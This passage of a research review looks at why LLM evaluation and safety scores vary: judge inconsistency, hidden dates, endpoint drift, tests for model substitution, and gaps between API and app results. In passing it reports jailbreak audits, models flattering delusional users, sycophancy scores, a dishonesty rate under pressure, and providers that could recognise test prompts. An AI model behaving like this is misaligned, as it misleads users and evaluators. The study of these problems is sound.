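Fixing the model version and setting the temperature to zero doesn't make a model judge fully consistent. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge that chose the better of two saved answers to each of 50 prompts. Over ten repeats at temperature zero, the average flip rate was 6.4%, and the judge was unanimous on 80% of the prompts. The overall winner was the same in every repeat. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports an average flip rate of 13.6% for judges that repeatedly compared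 identical answers. More than a quarter of the questions had flip rates above 20%.

Choosing the better of two good answers may be harder than recognising a refusal, so these rates don't carry over directly to safety grading. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), which also studied a judge of paired answers, gives the same caveat about its own results. Repeating a run with nothing changed altered 21.2% of the outcomes for individual prompts but moved the total score by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. Changing the judge moved the total score by up to four points.

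*MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both images and text, provides some evidence of steadier safety grading. Its judge scored the same answers three times, with very little variation. But the paper reports the variation in average scores, which can stay the same even when individual verdicts change.

Changing the grader can affect results more than repeating the run. Larsen had Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B label the same set of about 35,000 answers from two of the models, and the graders agreed on 89.1% of them. Llama classed 5.6% of the answers as full compliance and Claude 8.3%, so the measured compliance rate was about 50% higher with Claude. When Larsen kept only the answers the graders agreed on, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. The flips that remained suggest that much of the instability is real, but the drop doesn't measure grader error, because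 the filter also removes borderline answers that the model may have produced at random.

The two sources of variation can also interact. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges gave inconsistent verdicts on paraphrases and translations of the same answer. A rounding difference might therefore change a few words of an answer without changing its content, and the new wording might then change the verdict. Regrading identical texts would not detect this effect.

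### A hidden date in the system prompt

Many providers add the current date to the system prompt so that the model can answer questions about time. The complete prompt therefore changes each day even when the customer's text stays the same. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on questions whose answers don't depend on the date. They tried every date in 2024, kept everything else fixed, and measured the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst dates.

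| Test | Average gap, nine models | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 2.3 points | 3.5 (GPT-OSS 120B) |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 3.8 points | 6.1 (GPT-OSS 120B) |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.5 points | 2.5 (GPT-OSS 120B) |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 7.8 points | 14.4 (GPT-OSS 120B) |
| HumanEval (programming) | 4.8 points | 7.3 (Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B) |

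The gaps were largest on tests that require long answers, where an early change can affect more of the text. They were large enough to change the models' ranking. On MMLU, Qwen3-Next led with the date set to 26 June 2024, and GPT-OSS 120B led with it set to 27 June. When the researchers fixed the date, seed and other settings, repeated runs gave identical outputs. No date was consistently better, and a date that raised one model's score was about as likely to lower another's.

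The table makes the effect look larger than it usually is because it compares the best and worst dates in a whole year. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also calculated the standard deviation as a share of average accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. It was 0.78% across dates, 0.78% across six wordings of the system prompt, 0.61% across batch sizes and 0.52% across number formats. The model seems to be sensitive to small changes in the prompt in general, and the date changes every day without the tester doing anything.

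The researchers also sent the multiple-choice tests to a dated snapshot of GPT-5.1 through OpenAI's API on seven consecutive days in December 2025, with temperature zero and reasoning off. Accuracy on GPQA varied by up to 4 points over the week, but two runs on the same day always gave identical scores. This fits the idea that the date caused the variation. However, the researchers couldn't set the date, so anything else that OpenAI changed overnight could have produced the same pattern.

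The date mostly affected questions on which the models were already unsure. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the average probability of the chosen answer was 84% on questions where the answer never changed and 42% on those where it did. Borderline safety prompts might be vulnerable in the same way, but none of these tests measured refusals. Researchers with an open model can delete the date or hold it constant, while customers of a public endpoint can usually only record it.

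### From controlled machines to a commercial endpoint

Most of these experiments can show that a condition can change an answer, but not how often it does so in a commercial system. Larsen tested models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, without system prompts or filters, using plain requests without jailbreaks. A larger model might answer more consistently. An input filter might hide the model's inconsistency by blocking borderline prompts every time, or it might add inconsistency of its own. At a public endpoint, batch size, hardware, date and hidden instructions can all change at once, and the tester may not be able to set the temperature.

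Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested eight open models on one company's commercial endpoint. Each model had to read a prompt and list the rules and conditions in it. Sarkar used 22 prompts, not all of them with every model, and repeated each call two to five times with caching off so that the software couldn't return a stored answer. Sarkar measured agreement between two lists by dividing the number of items in both by the number in either. Two lists of ten items with eight in common would score 8/12, or 0.67.

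Average agreement ranged from 0.39 for GPT-OSS 120B to 0.96 for MiniMax M2.1. Only 28% of the 127 combinations of model and prompt returned the same items every time. These figures don't isolate a cause. Sarkar notes that if the company had quietly replaced a model, the result would have looked like ordinary variation between runs.

Sarkar then tested the stability of the eight models' ranking by drawing 10,000 random samples of the prompts and re-ranking the models on each. GPT-OSS 120B stayed last in 99% of the usable samples. The top two models kept their places in only 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. The data were therefore sufficient to identify the least consistent model, but not the most consistent one.

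Sarkar had tested some combinations in more than one round and needed a rule for which result to keep. Preferring the round with the larger time budget gave the 28% figure above, while preferring the earliest round gave 20.5%. Both rules were reasonable, but switching between them, without collecting any new answers, changed the results for four of the eight models.

The audit also led Sarkar to withdraw a finding. An earlier version of the study had described models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu as "structurally inaccessible", after all 27 logged attempts to use DeepSeek V3.1 had failed. But Sarkar's software stopped waiting after 60 seconds and recorded slow answers as failed connections. Reasoning models can take that long, and in a later check of 11 models, one needed 77.7 seconds to produce a valid answer. The claim about Zhipu had been wrong from the start, because the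 company's model had succeeded five times.

Sarkar considers the timeout the most likely cause of the DeepSeek failures but couldn't confirm it. The company running the endpoint had retired DeepSeek V3.1 on 15 July 2026, along with four of the eight models in the ranking, so Sarkar couldn't repeat the calls with a longer limit.

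## Monitoring live endpoints for unannounced changes

Drift is a change in a system's behaviour while its public name stays the same. Neither Sarkar's repeated calls nor a single safety score can distinguish drift from ordinary variation between runs. To detect it, researchers either send the same requests to the same model name at different times or compare an endpoint's answers with those of a reference copy of the model.

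### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on mathematics, programming, medical exam questions and several other tasks. The June version of GPT-4 answered sensitive questions directly less often than the March version. Both versions were dated snapshots, so the study showed how much a customer's results could change when an alias moved from one snapshot to the next, but it did not detect a change behind a fixed name.

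The most dramatic result concerned prime numbers. In the July 2023 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying primes had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. The final version tested 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, and accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June model had called 98.7% of the numbers composite. A model that always answers "composite" scores 0% on primes and 50% on an even mix, regardless of its arithmetic ability.

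The June model had also stopped writing out its reasoning, even though the prompt asked for it step by step, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. Without that instruction, the March model scored 59.6% and the June model 51.0%, a much smaller gap. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from a change in how GPT-4 followed the instruction, and another prompt might have recovered the lost accuracy. Similarly, a model that refuses more sensitive questions in June may be as capable of answering them as it was in March, and a jailbreak might still elicit the answers.

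Later studies tracked a single model name over time. *ChatLog* (2023) tested ChatGPT monthly and found that its score on a reading-comprehension test fell from 58.1 in March to 48.2 in April. Its score for recognising emotions in text rose from 24.9 in June to 28.9 in July, then fell to 25.1 by September. The largest shifts came between March and April and between June and July, and results were stable in between, which suggests OpenAI replaced the model at those points.

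In a more recent case, described in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. They used an API name that OpenAI can point at updated versions, but two measurements can't show when the change happened or what caused it. *A Calibrated Instrument* also criticises all of these studies for not stating the smallest change they could have detected. Chen and colleagues at least measured the background noise by asking the same version the same questions again, and its answers differed at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%.

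### Tracking log probabilities

Full benchmarks are expensive to run continuously. One developer tested five models four times a day but gave up after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Their own method asks for a single token of output and compares the log probabilities of possible next tokens. It has five steps:

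1. Send the endpoint the one-letter prompt "x". Request one token of output and the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates. Endpoints that offer these values return between five and 20 of them.
2. Repeat the request to collect a sample. The values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, partly because of the batching noise described in the previous section.
3. Collect a second sample later, and average each candidate token's log probability within each sample.
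4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences across all tokens. Call the result S.
5. Shuffle all the requests into two random groups many times and recalculate S each time. If random groups rarely produce an S as large as the real one, the endpoint has probably changed.

For example, if a token's average log probability drops from −0.7 to −0.9, its probability falls from about 50% to 41%, and it contributes 0.2 to the average in step 4.

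Chauvin and colleagues tested log-probability tracking on five small open models and 290 altered copies, made by training the models slightly further, adding random noise to their weights or deleting some of the weights. The method reliably detected a copy with one weight in 1,024 removed, while a rival test that compares whole answers did so only when half the weights were missing. Log-probability tracking had more trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of training that makes very small adjustments. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

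The team then monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's sample with the next and flagged a difference only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with downloadable weights, which customers might have expected to be the most stable.

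Nobody has confirmed what these changes were. The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Without confirmation, the researchers can't calculate a false-alarm rate for the live data. At least one of the 37 changes was probably trivial. The names of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a change in how the software converts tokens to text.

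The method also can't show whether a change matters for safety. The prompt "x" is harmless, so a provider could replace its filter for cyberattack requests without affecting the result. The method requires log probabilities, which only 23% of responding endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter returned. Some of the newest models from OpenAI and xAI no longer return them.

### Comparing the text of answers

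Other methods need only the text an endpoint returns. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare a sample of the endpoint's output with a sample from a reference, which can be a local copy of the model or the same endpoint on an earlier date. They sent 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each source.

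The test measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then calculates

distance = (similarity within the reference sample) + (similarity within the endpoint sample) − 2 × (similarity between the samples)

If two answers to a prompt match at 12 of 50 positions on average, whether they come from the same sample or different ones, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0. If answers from different samples match at only 9 positions, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. Simulations or random shuffling show how large a distance chance alone would produce.

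In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 each. It flagged 11. If all 31 had matched Meta's weights, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have flagged one or two. Some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than an entirely different model would have been.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares one answer per prompt from the endpoint with 100 from a trusted local copy of the model. The method scores each answer by how far down the local model's list of likely next tokens each of its tokens appears, then ranks the endpoint's answer among the 100 local ones. If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall at any rank, so over many prompts the ranks should spread evenly. A cluster at one end suggests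 a different model. For 100 prompts, the tester pays for 100 API calls and generates 10,000 answers locally.

The rank test was good at detecting hidden system prompts that act as jailbreaks, its most relevant result for safety. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that received such a prompt from none to all. Averaged over that range, the test detected the change 86% to 90% of the time.

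The newest method, from October 2026, targets a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, collect one answer to each of 200 prompts and proceed as follows:

1. Run the claimed model locally over each answer and record how surprising each token is, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it.
2. Compare that surprise with what the model would produce on average at the same point. For an answer with tokens t, the score is z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²), where s_t is the actual surprise, H_t its expected value and σ_t² its variance.
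3. Choose one temperature for the whole batch, so that the scores balance out around zero. This removes shifts that affect every answer, such as a provider's choice of a higher temperature.
4. Count the answers that still score above 3.
5. Flag the endpoint if the count exceeds the highest that honest settings would normally produce. In the four test conditions, the limit was between five and eight answers out of 200.

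The table gives the results each method's designers reported. The designers tested their methods on different kinds of change, so the methods can't be ranked by detection rate.

| Method | What the tester needs | Requests per test | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities from the endpoint | 10 per period | Gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one 91.5% of the time | Unknown for live endpoints |
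| Two-sample test | Reference answers, generated with the same settings | About 250 | Median of 77% for compressed or watermarked models | Set at 5% |
| Rank-based test | The model's weights | 100 | 39% to 64% for 4-bit copies and 5% to 13% for 8-bit copies, averaged over all substitution rates | 6% to 9% for the same model on another type of GPU |
| API-TAIL | The model's weights | 200 | 33% to 100% when the main substitute answers 10% of requests | At most 6.9% on 26 ordinary endpoints |

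API-TAIL's detection rate depends heavily on which model is substituted. The test almost always detected a model from another company, but it rarely detected the previous release of the same model when that release came from the developer's own platform and gave long answers. Even when this older release answered a quarter of the requests, the test flagged the endpoint in at most 7% of trials.

These requirements rule out most of the methods for closed models such as GPT and Claude, because outsiders don't have the weights. The two-sample test is the exception because, as *DiFR* (2025) points out, it requires only samples of text. A tester could save ten answers to each benchmark prompt in September, collect ten more in October and compare the two sets. Gao and colleagues note that the test can also compare whether answers pass an automatic check. If that check were a safety grader, the test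 would detect changes in verdicts without being affected by changes in wording, but it would miss many other differences. Sending each harmful prompt ten times might also trigger the provider's account restrictions.

### When honest endpoints look dishonest

Two providers can run identical weights and still return noticeably different text. They may use different temperatures, exclude unlikely tokens, penalize repeated words or add a default system prompt, often without documenting it. A test that compares the endpoint with a single reference configuration can wrongly flag any of these choices as model substitution.

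A two-sample test can flag an endpoint over a difference as small as a missing space. In trials by Zhu and colleagues, the test flagged the Mistral model served by Hugging Face every time. They found that the endpoint left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted all the text by one position. After they restored the space, the test flagged the model in 21% of trials.

Mei and colleagues found that the developer of Qwen3.8-27B, one of the models they tested, appeared to serve it with a strong penalty against repetition. When they left such penalties out of their range of honest settings, API-TAIL flagged the developer's own endpoint for substitution in 27% of trials. Including the penalties reduced this to 3.5%.

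A wider definition of honest service makes real substitution harder to detect. Mei and colleagues recalibrated the two-sample and rank-based tests against the same broad range of settings. With 200 requests, neither test ever detected a cheaper model that answered 10% of them. Mei and colleagues designed a competing method and used adapted versions of these tests, so an independent team might get better results from them.

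Some of these false alarms would be useful for a safety benchmark. One provider documents that it adds its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged its endpoint in 79% of trials with short answers and 99% with long ones. Those flags would count as errors in a test for swapped weights, but a system prompt can change how often a model refuses, so anyone comparing two safety scores would want to know about it.

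### Providers that recognise a test

Monitoring assumes that the provider treats test prompts like any other traffic. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) considers how a provider could try to avoid detection by recognising prompts from well-known benchmarks, sending those to the genuine model and answering all other prompts with a cheaper one. The published score would then be accurate for the genuine model but not for the one customers get. The paper analyses this as a possibility and does not accuse any company of doing it.

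A provider could recognise a safety benchmark's prompts more easily if they are public, and apply stricter filters to them. Keeping the prompts private reduces this risk, as does making them resemble ordinary conversation, which is one reason Zhu and colleagues tested with real user requests. But thousands of harmful requests from one account will stand out, however original they are.

Cai and colleagues also found that the two-sample test did no better than chance when a provider mixed in 20% of its answers from a compressed copy of the model. Text classifiers trained to distinguish original models from compressed copies were right about half the time. Ordinary benchmarks were little better, with Llama 3 70B scoring 78.2% on MMLU and its compressed version 77.8%. Asking a model to identify itself usually revealed its family but not its size or precision, and a system prompt could make it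 claim to be another company's model.

The strongest remedy that Cai and colleagues discuss is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can certify which code and weights it is running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced the number of tokens generated per second by less than 3%. The provider would have to adopt the system, and customers would then have to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the provider.

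### Serving faults at Anthropic

A service can also change by accident. Anthropic reported in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) that three overlapping infrastructure bugs had degraded some of Claude's answers in August and early September. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, a compiler fault, interfered with the choice of the next token.

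Customers were still using the same model names, and Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Its own evaluations had not detected the problems users were reporting.

At the initial rate of 0.8%, about eight prompts in a 1,000-prompt benchmark would have gone to the wrong servers, too few to affect most scores noticeably. At 16%, 160 would have. The fault also affected users unevenly, because a conversation that reached a wrong server was likely to stay there. Two careful testers could therefore have got different results for the same model on the same day. Anthropic described a loss of quality but did not report whether the bugs affected refusals.

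### How stable pinned models have been

A customer who chooses a snapshot relies on the provider's promise not to change it. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, quote OpenAI's promise that a "pinned model is stable, meaning that we won't make changes that impact the ...". They add that nobody has shown how well OpenAI keeps this promise.

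The best available evidence mildly favours OpenAI. Chauvin and colleagues found no changes on the 19 OpenAI endpoints they monitored for a combined 6.9 years, whereas the average rate across all ten providers would have produced about six. However, if each endpoint changed once every two to three years on average, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no changes in that time. Their strict threshold would also have missed small changes. They did detect a change to OpenAI's gpt-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud, but the model name was undated, so Microsoft may just have moved an alias to a newer snapshot.

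The promise can't mean that outputs will be identical. GPT-4.1's log probabilities fluctuated around a steady average during two weeks of monitoring in August 2025, and small fluctuations can change the text of an answer. A GPT-5.1 snapshot's score on a science test also varied by up to 4 points from day to day, possibly because of the date in its hidden instructions. At most, the promise can mean that the probabilities behind the answers stay about the same. It also covers only the model, not the filters and account checks around it.

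The evidence is dated, since Chauvin and colleagues monitored only models from 2025 and earlier. Outsiders can't repeat their check on OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, because it doesn't return log probabilities.

### Rerunning published studies

Angermeir and colleagues tried to reproduce published results that depended on commercial models. They examined 85 papers from two software engineering conferences in 2024, of which 69 used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of those came with code and data that seemed complete, and only five of the 18 could be run. The team repeated each experiment up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per study, and checked whether the published figure fell within the range that covered 95% of their results. They partially reproduced two of the five studies and failed to reproduce the other three.

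The largest discrepancy was in a study of how well language models translate code between programming languages. The original paper reported a success rate of 79.9% for translations from Python, while 15 reruns gave rates of 45.6% to 55.3%. The paper named the model only as GPT-4, so Angermeir and colleagues had to guess which snapshot to use. They can't tell whether the gap came from the model, the software they rebuilt or an error in the original.

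Whether a result counts as reproduced also depends on how much it varies between runs. In a study of software that analyses computer logs, some figures counted as failures although they missed the range by less than one percentage point. In a study of security flaws in code, one measure ranged from 50% to 82% across 30 identical runs. The published figure of 75.2% fell within that range, but the range was wide enough to include almost any plausible result.

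Most of the studies failed before anyone could compare results, usually because of missing files, incompatible software or faulty code, so these numbers don't measure drift. The only cause specific to commercial models was model retirement, which affected at least four of the 18. Ten of the 18 did not specify a dated model version in their code, so their results might have been impossible to repeat even if OpenAI had kept every model available.

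### What retirement does to a published score

When a provider retires a snapshot, nobody can check its published score. One of the five studies that Angermeir and colleagues reran had mostly used code-davinci-002, an early OpenAI programming model. OpenAI had withdrawn the model, so the researchers could test only the smaller part of the study that used GPT-3.5.

If the testers saved a model's raw answers to a safety benchmark, others can regrade them and find errors in the original verdicts even after the model is no longer available. But nobody can then collect more answers to measure random variation, try new jailbreaks or add the harmless prompts that the benchmark lacked. If the testers saved only the score, even a simple grading error may be impossible to find.

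Retiring a model also makes it harder to compare with newer ones. If its successor has a lower harmful-compliance rate, the system may have changed, or the new testers may have defined compliance more strictly. Rerunning the old model alongside the new one could help separate these explanations, but only while the old model is still available.

Models with downloadable weights are easier to preserve because anyone with enough hardware can keep running them after a provider withdraws its endpoint. But the provider's filters and hidden instructions disappear with the endpoint, so a local copy can't reproduce a score that came from the whole system.

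## Side-by-side tests of the API, the app and other access paths

The same prompts sent to the same company on the same day can reach different systems if one tester uses the API and another uses the app. Several teams have run one set of tests through both to see how much the results differ. In some cases the difference was large enough to change which of two versions looked better.

### The McGill audit

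*Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI for McGill University in May and June 2026. The researchers wrote ten harmful goals based on a Canadian online safety bill, which covers harms such as inciting violence and inducing children to hurt themselves. An automated attacker pursued each goal in six conversations of up to 20 turns, three in English and three in French. That made 60 conversations for each of seven systems, or 420 in total. An attack succeeded if the chatbot answered without refusing and a separate grading model rated the answer convincing and specific.

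Attacks succeeded in 145 of the 420 conversations (35%), but the rate varied widely between systems. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Steel and colleagues give for each language.

| Chatbot | Successful attacks through the API | Model behind the API | Successful attacks in the app | Model behind the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 37 of 60 (62%) | GPT-5.3-chat | 23 of 60 (38%) | GPT-5.3-mini (93%), GPT-5.5 (7%) |
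| Gemini | 37 of 60 (62%) | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 40 of 60 (67%) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (60%), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (40%) |
| Claude | 1 of 60 (2%) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 of 60 (7%) | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Meta AI | No public API at the time | | 3 of 60 (5%) | Not known |

If the conversations were independent of one another, chance would produce a gap as large as ChatGPT's less than one time in 50. However, the app and the API were running different models, so the app's protections may not explain its lower rate. The researchers' free app account mostly got GPT-5.3-mini, a smaller model than the one they tested through the API. Some conversations started on the flagship GPT-5.5 and switched to the smaller model partway through.

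The smaller model may refuse more often than GPT-5.3-chat. It may also write vaguer answers, which would lower the success rate even if it refused no more often, because the grader rewards convincing and specific answers. Or it may be easier to attack, in which case the app's protections lowered the success rate by more than the 24-point gap. The researchers saw no hard blocks in ChatGPT's app, so any filters or hidden instructions that lowered the success rate left no visible sign. Steel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the model and the app. They chose GPT-5.3-chat for the API tests because its capability lies between those of the two models in the app, but its refusal rate may not lie between theirs.

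They are less cautious about Gemini, and conclude that its app adds almost no protection to the model. But Gemini's app also served a different, lighter model 40% of the time. If that model is easier to attack, the app's protections could have offset some of that weakness, leaving the attack success rates through the app and the API nearly equal.

The comparison is cleanest for Claude, because both access paths used a model with the same name. Four attacks succeeded in Claude's app and one succeeded through the other path, but chance could easily produce that difference. All four successful attacks in the app involved help with making fake intimate images of real people.

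The researchers reached all three APIs through the gateway OpenRouter because many outside applications do the same. OpenRouter may pass a request to the developer's own endpoint or to another company that hosts the model, so part of any gap between API and app could come from the gateway.

Single results from this audit are unreliable. The researchers made three attempts at each of the 140 combinations of goal, language and system, and in 27% of combinations the attempts didn't all end the same way. The figure was 50% for Gemini and 35% for ChatGPT. The attacker wrote new messages each time, which caused some of the variation, so these percentages don't measure how often a chatbot would change its answer to identical prompts.

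Averages can also hide changes between versions. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash during the audit, so the team ran the API tests on both the new model and its predecessor. The overall attack success rate rose only slightly, from 58% to 62%. But successful attacks on the self-harm goals fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, while those on the child cyberbullying goal rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. The success rate rose from 57% to 77% in English and fell from 60% to 47% in French. These groups are small, but testers using only English prompts would have reached a different conclusion about the new version than testers using only French.

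Meta AI's low rate came mainly from a filter that blocked 87% of conversations, often at the harmless opening message. The filter might well block innocent questions on the same subject too. The audit didn't include a separate set of harmless requests, so it didn't measure how often this happens.

### When the access path decides which version looks better

Anthropic's own figures contain a clear reversal. In its online model reports, Anthropic (2026) compares Claude Sonnet 5.5 with Claude Sonnet 5 on political questions. The test uses 1,350 pairs of requests that ask for the same thing from opposing points of view. Anthropic tests each model through the API with no added instructions, and again with the system prompt from its chat website, claude.ai. One measure is how often the model acknowledges other points of view.

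| | Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | 45.7% | 41.4% | −4.3 points |
| claude.ai | 52.9% | 60.2% | +7.3 points |

Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other views less often than Sonnet 5 through the API but more often on claude.ai. The claude.ai prompt, which includes an instruction to engage even-handedly across viewpoints, seems to have had more effect on Sonnet 5.5, since the gap between the API and claude.ai is 18.8 points for that model and 7.2 for Sonnet 5. If so, Sonnet 5.5 may be better at following such instructions but slightly less likely to mention other views without them.

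Anthropic doesn't give a margin of error for these figures. If each pair of requests were an independent observation, the drop on the API would be a little over twice its standard error, and the rise on claude.ai would be nearly four times its standard error. The pairs cover only 150 topics, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The drop on the API is the less certain of the two changes. Another Claude model graded the answers.

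Another measure in the same test showed no such reversal. Sonnet 5.5 was better than Sonnet 5 at giving both sides answers of similar depth and quality, both through the API and on claude.ai. The score rose from 86.2% to 97.9% through the API and from 95.7% to 99.0% on claude.ai. The gain was much smaller on claude.ai because the old model's instructions there had already corrected most of the problem.

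Two other comparisons from Anthropic concern safety more directly. On requests that could reinforce disordered eating, Claude Opus 5.5 gave a harmless response slightly less often than Opus 5 through the API (95.64% against 96.89%), but on claude.ai the difference between the two models was within the margin of error. In long conversations in which a simulated user sought help with election misinformation or voter intimidation, Claude Haiku 5.5 responded appropriately throughout in 99% of cases through the API and 98% on claude.ai. The older Haiku 4.5 did so in 93% of cases through the API and 87% on claude.ai, even though claude.ai added instructions that the bare API did not.

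Independent researchers have found reversals too. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks between March and May 2026. They submitted each question to the API and the app within seconds, so an update between the two runs was unlikely to explain a difference. They repeated every question five times, each time in a new chat, and turned off memory and other personal settings in the apps.

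All seven systems scored lower in the app, by 3.4 percentage points on average. On BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes, GPT-5.4 Thinking beat GPT-5.3 Instant through the API, 92.8% to 91.5%, but trailed it in the app, 90.8% to 93.9%. The researchers used 200 BBQ questions, so these gaps amount to about three questions through the API and six in the app. A reversal that small would matter little to most users, but it could change the order of a leaderboard.

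The largest gap was on a test of sycophancy, where Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API than in the app. The test measures whether a model takes the user's side in a moral dispute even when the researchers reverse the roles. None of the nine benchmarks measured compliance with harmful requests, so the 3.4-point average can't be used to estimate a safety score.

Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the app. For five of the systems, they added system prompts that people had published online as the apps' hidden instructions. The API's answers then varied from run to run about as much as the app's, but the average size of the accuracy gap only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. (This average ignores the direction of each gap, so it is larger than 3.4.) On two of the benchmarks, they also tested changing the temperature, which had no significant effect, and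 the amount of reasoning, which mattered for only one model on one benchmark.

This suggests that an outsider can't turn an API score into an app score by copying a few settings. However, the published instructions may have been incomplete or out of date, and the researchers couldn't confirm that the app and the API used the same weights. One of their API names, `gpt-5.3-chat-latest`, is an alias. Some of the apparent effect of the app could therefore come from a difference between models, as in the McGill audit.

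The direction of the gap can also vary between models from the same company. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 in 56 long conversations with a simulated user who held conspiratorial or delusional beliefs. Research assistants pasted the messages into the app by hand and graded the answers for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and for helpful behaviour, such as suggesting outside help. ChatGPT-4o showed almost twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app. ChatGPT-5 showed more harmful behaviour in the app, but the gap was smaller.

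ChatGPT-5 looked better than ChatGPT-4o in both the app and the API. In the app, ChatGPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as ChatGPT-5. Combined with the gaps between app and API results, this implies a ratio of roughly six or more through the API, so an API test would have made the improvement look about twice as large as it was for app users.

The study had only 14 conversations for each model and access path, and its two human graders agreed only moderately. Kirgis and colleagues used API names that OpenAI provides for evaluating the models in the app, and assumed that the underlying models were the same. This assumption may be wrong, because the behaviour behind the ChatGPT-5 name had already changed once and the app may have been updated at other times. They also point out that ChatGPT can move a sensitive conversation to a reasoning model, which testers cannot study at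 scale through the API.

### Grok 4 through the API and on the web

Developers could avoid some of this uncertainty by testing both access paths themselves. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports separate results for Grok 4 API, which xAI sells to businesses, and Grok 4 Web, its consumer version.

| Test | Grok 4 API | Grok 4 Web |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The same, with a jailbreak in the user's message | 0.00 | 0.01 |
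| The same, with a jailbreak in the system message | 0.01 | Not tested |
| BioLP-Bench (finding errors in laboratory protocols) | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| VCT (practical virology) | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| WMDP Bio (biology relevant to weapons) | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| WMDP Chem (chemistry relevant to weapons) | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Nearly all the refusal results are zero, so they don't show whether the two systems differ. A harder set of prompts might have shown a difference. xAI left the system-message jailbreak out of the web tests because only API users can write their own system message.

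The most surprising result is on the virology test, VCT, where the web version scored 11 points higher even though xAI had removed its safeguards for all four knowledge tests. The web version also scored 3 points lower on BioLP-Bench, so neither version was consistently better. xAI doesn't explain the VCT gap in the card. Something else may have differed, such as the instructions or available tools, or scores may vary this much between runs.

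Many of the card's other figures cover only one access path. The API version completed 14% of harmful tasks on AgentHarm, a test of AI agents, and had a dishonesty rate of 43% on a test that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs. The card has no matching figures for the web version, which may have a different system prompt, so readers can't tell from the API score how honest Grok 4 was in the consumer app.

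### Does RefusalBench measure models or access paths?

Researchers who use only APIs face a related problem, because each company's models come with that company's own filters and instructions. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 questions about protein design to 19 models in May 2026, five times each. Each group of three questions described the same kind of task but named proteins of different risk: a human protein, one from a dangerous pathogen, and one from a toxin or an organism under strict government control.

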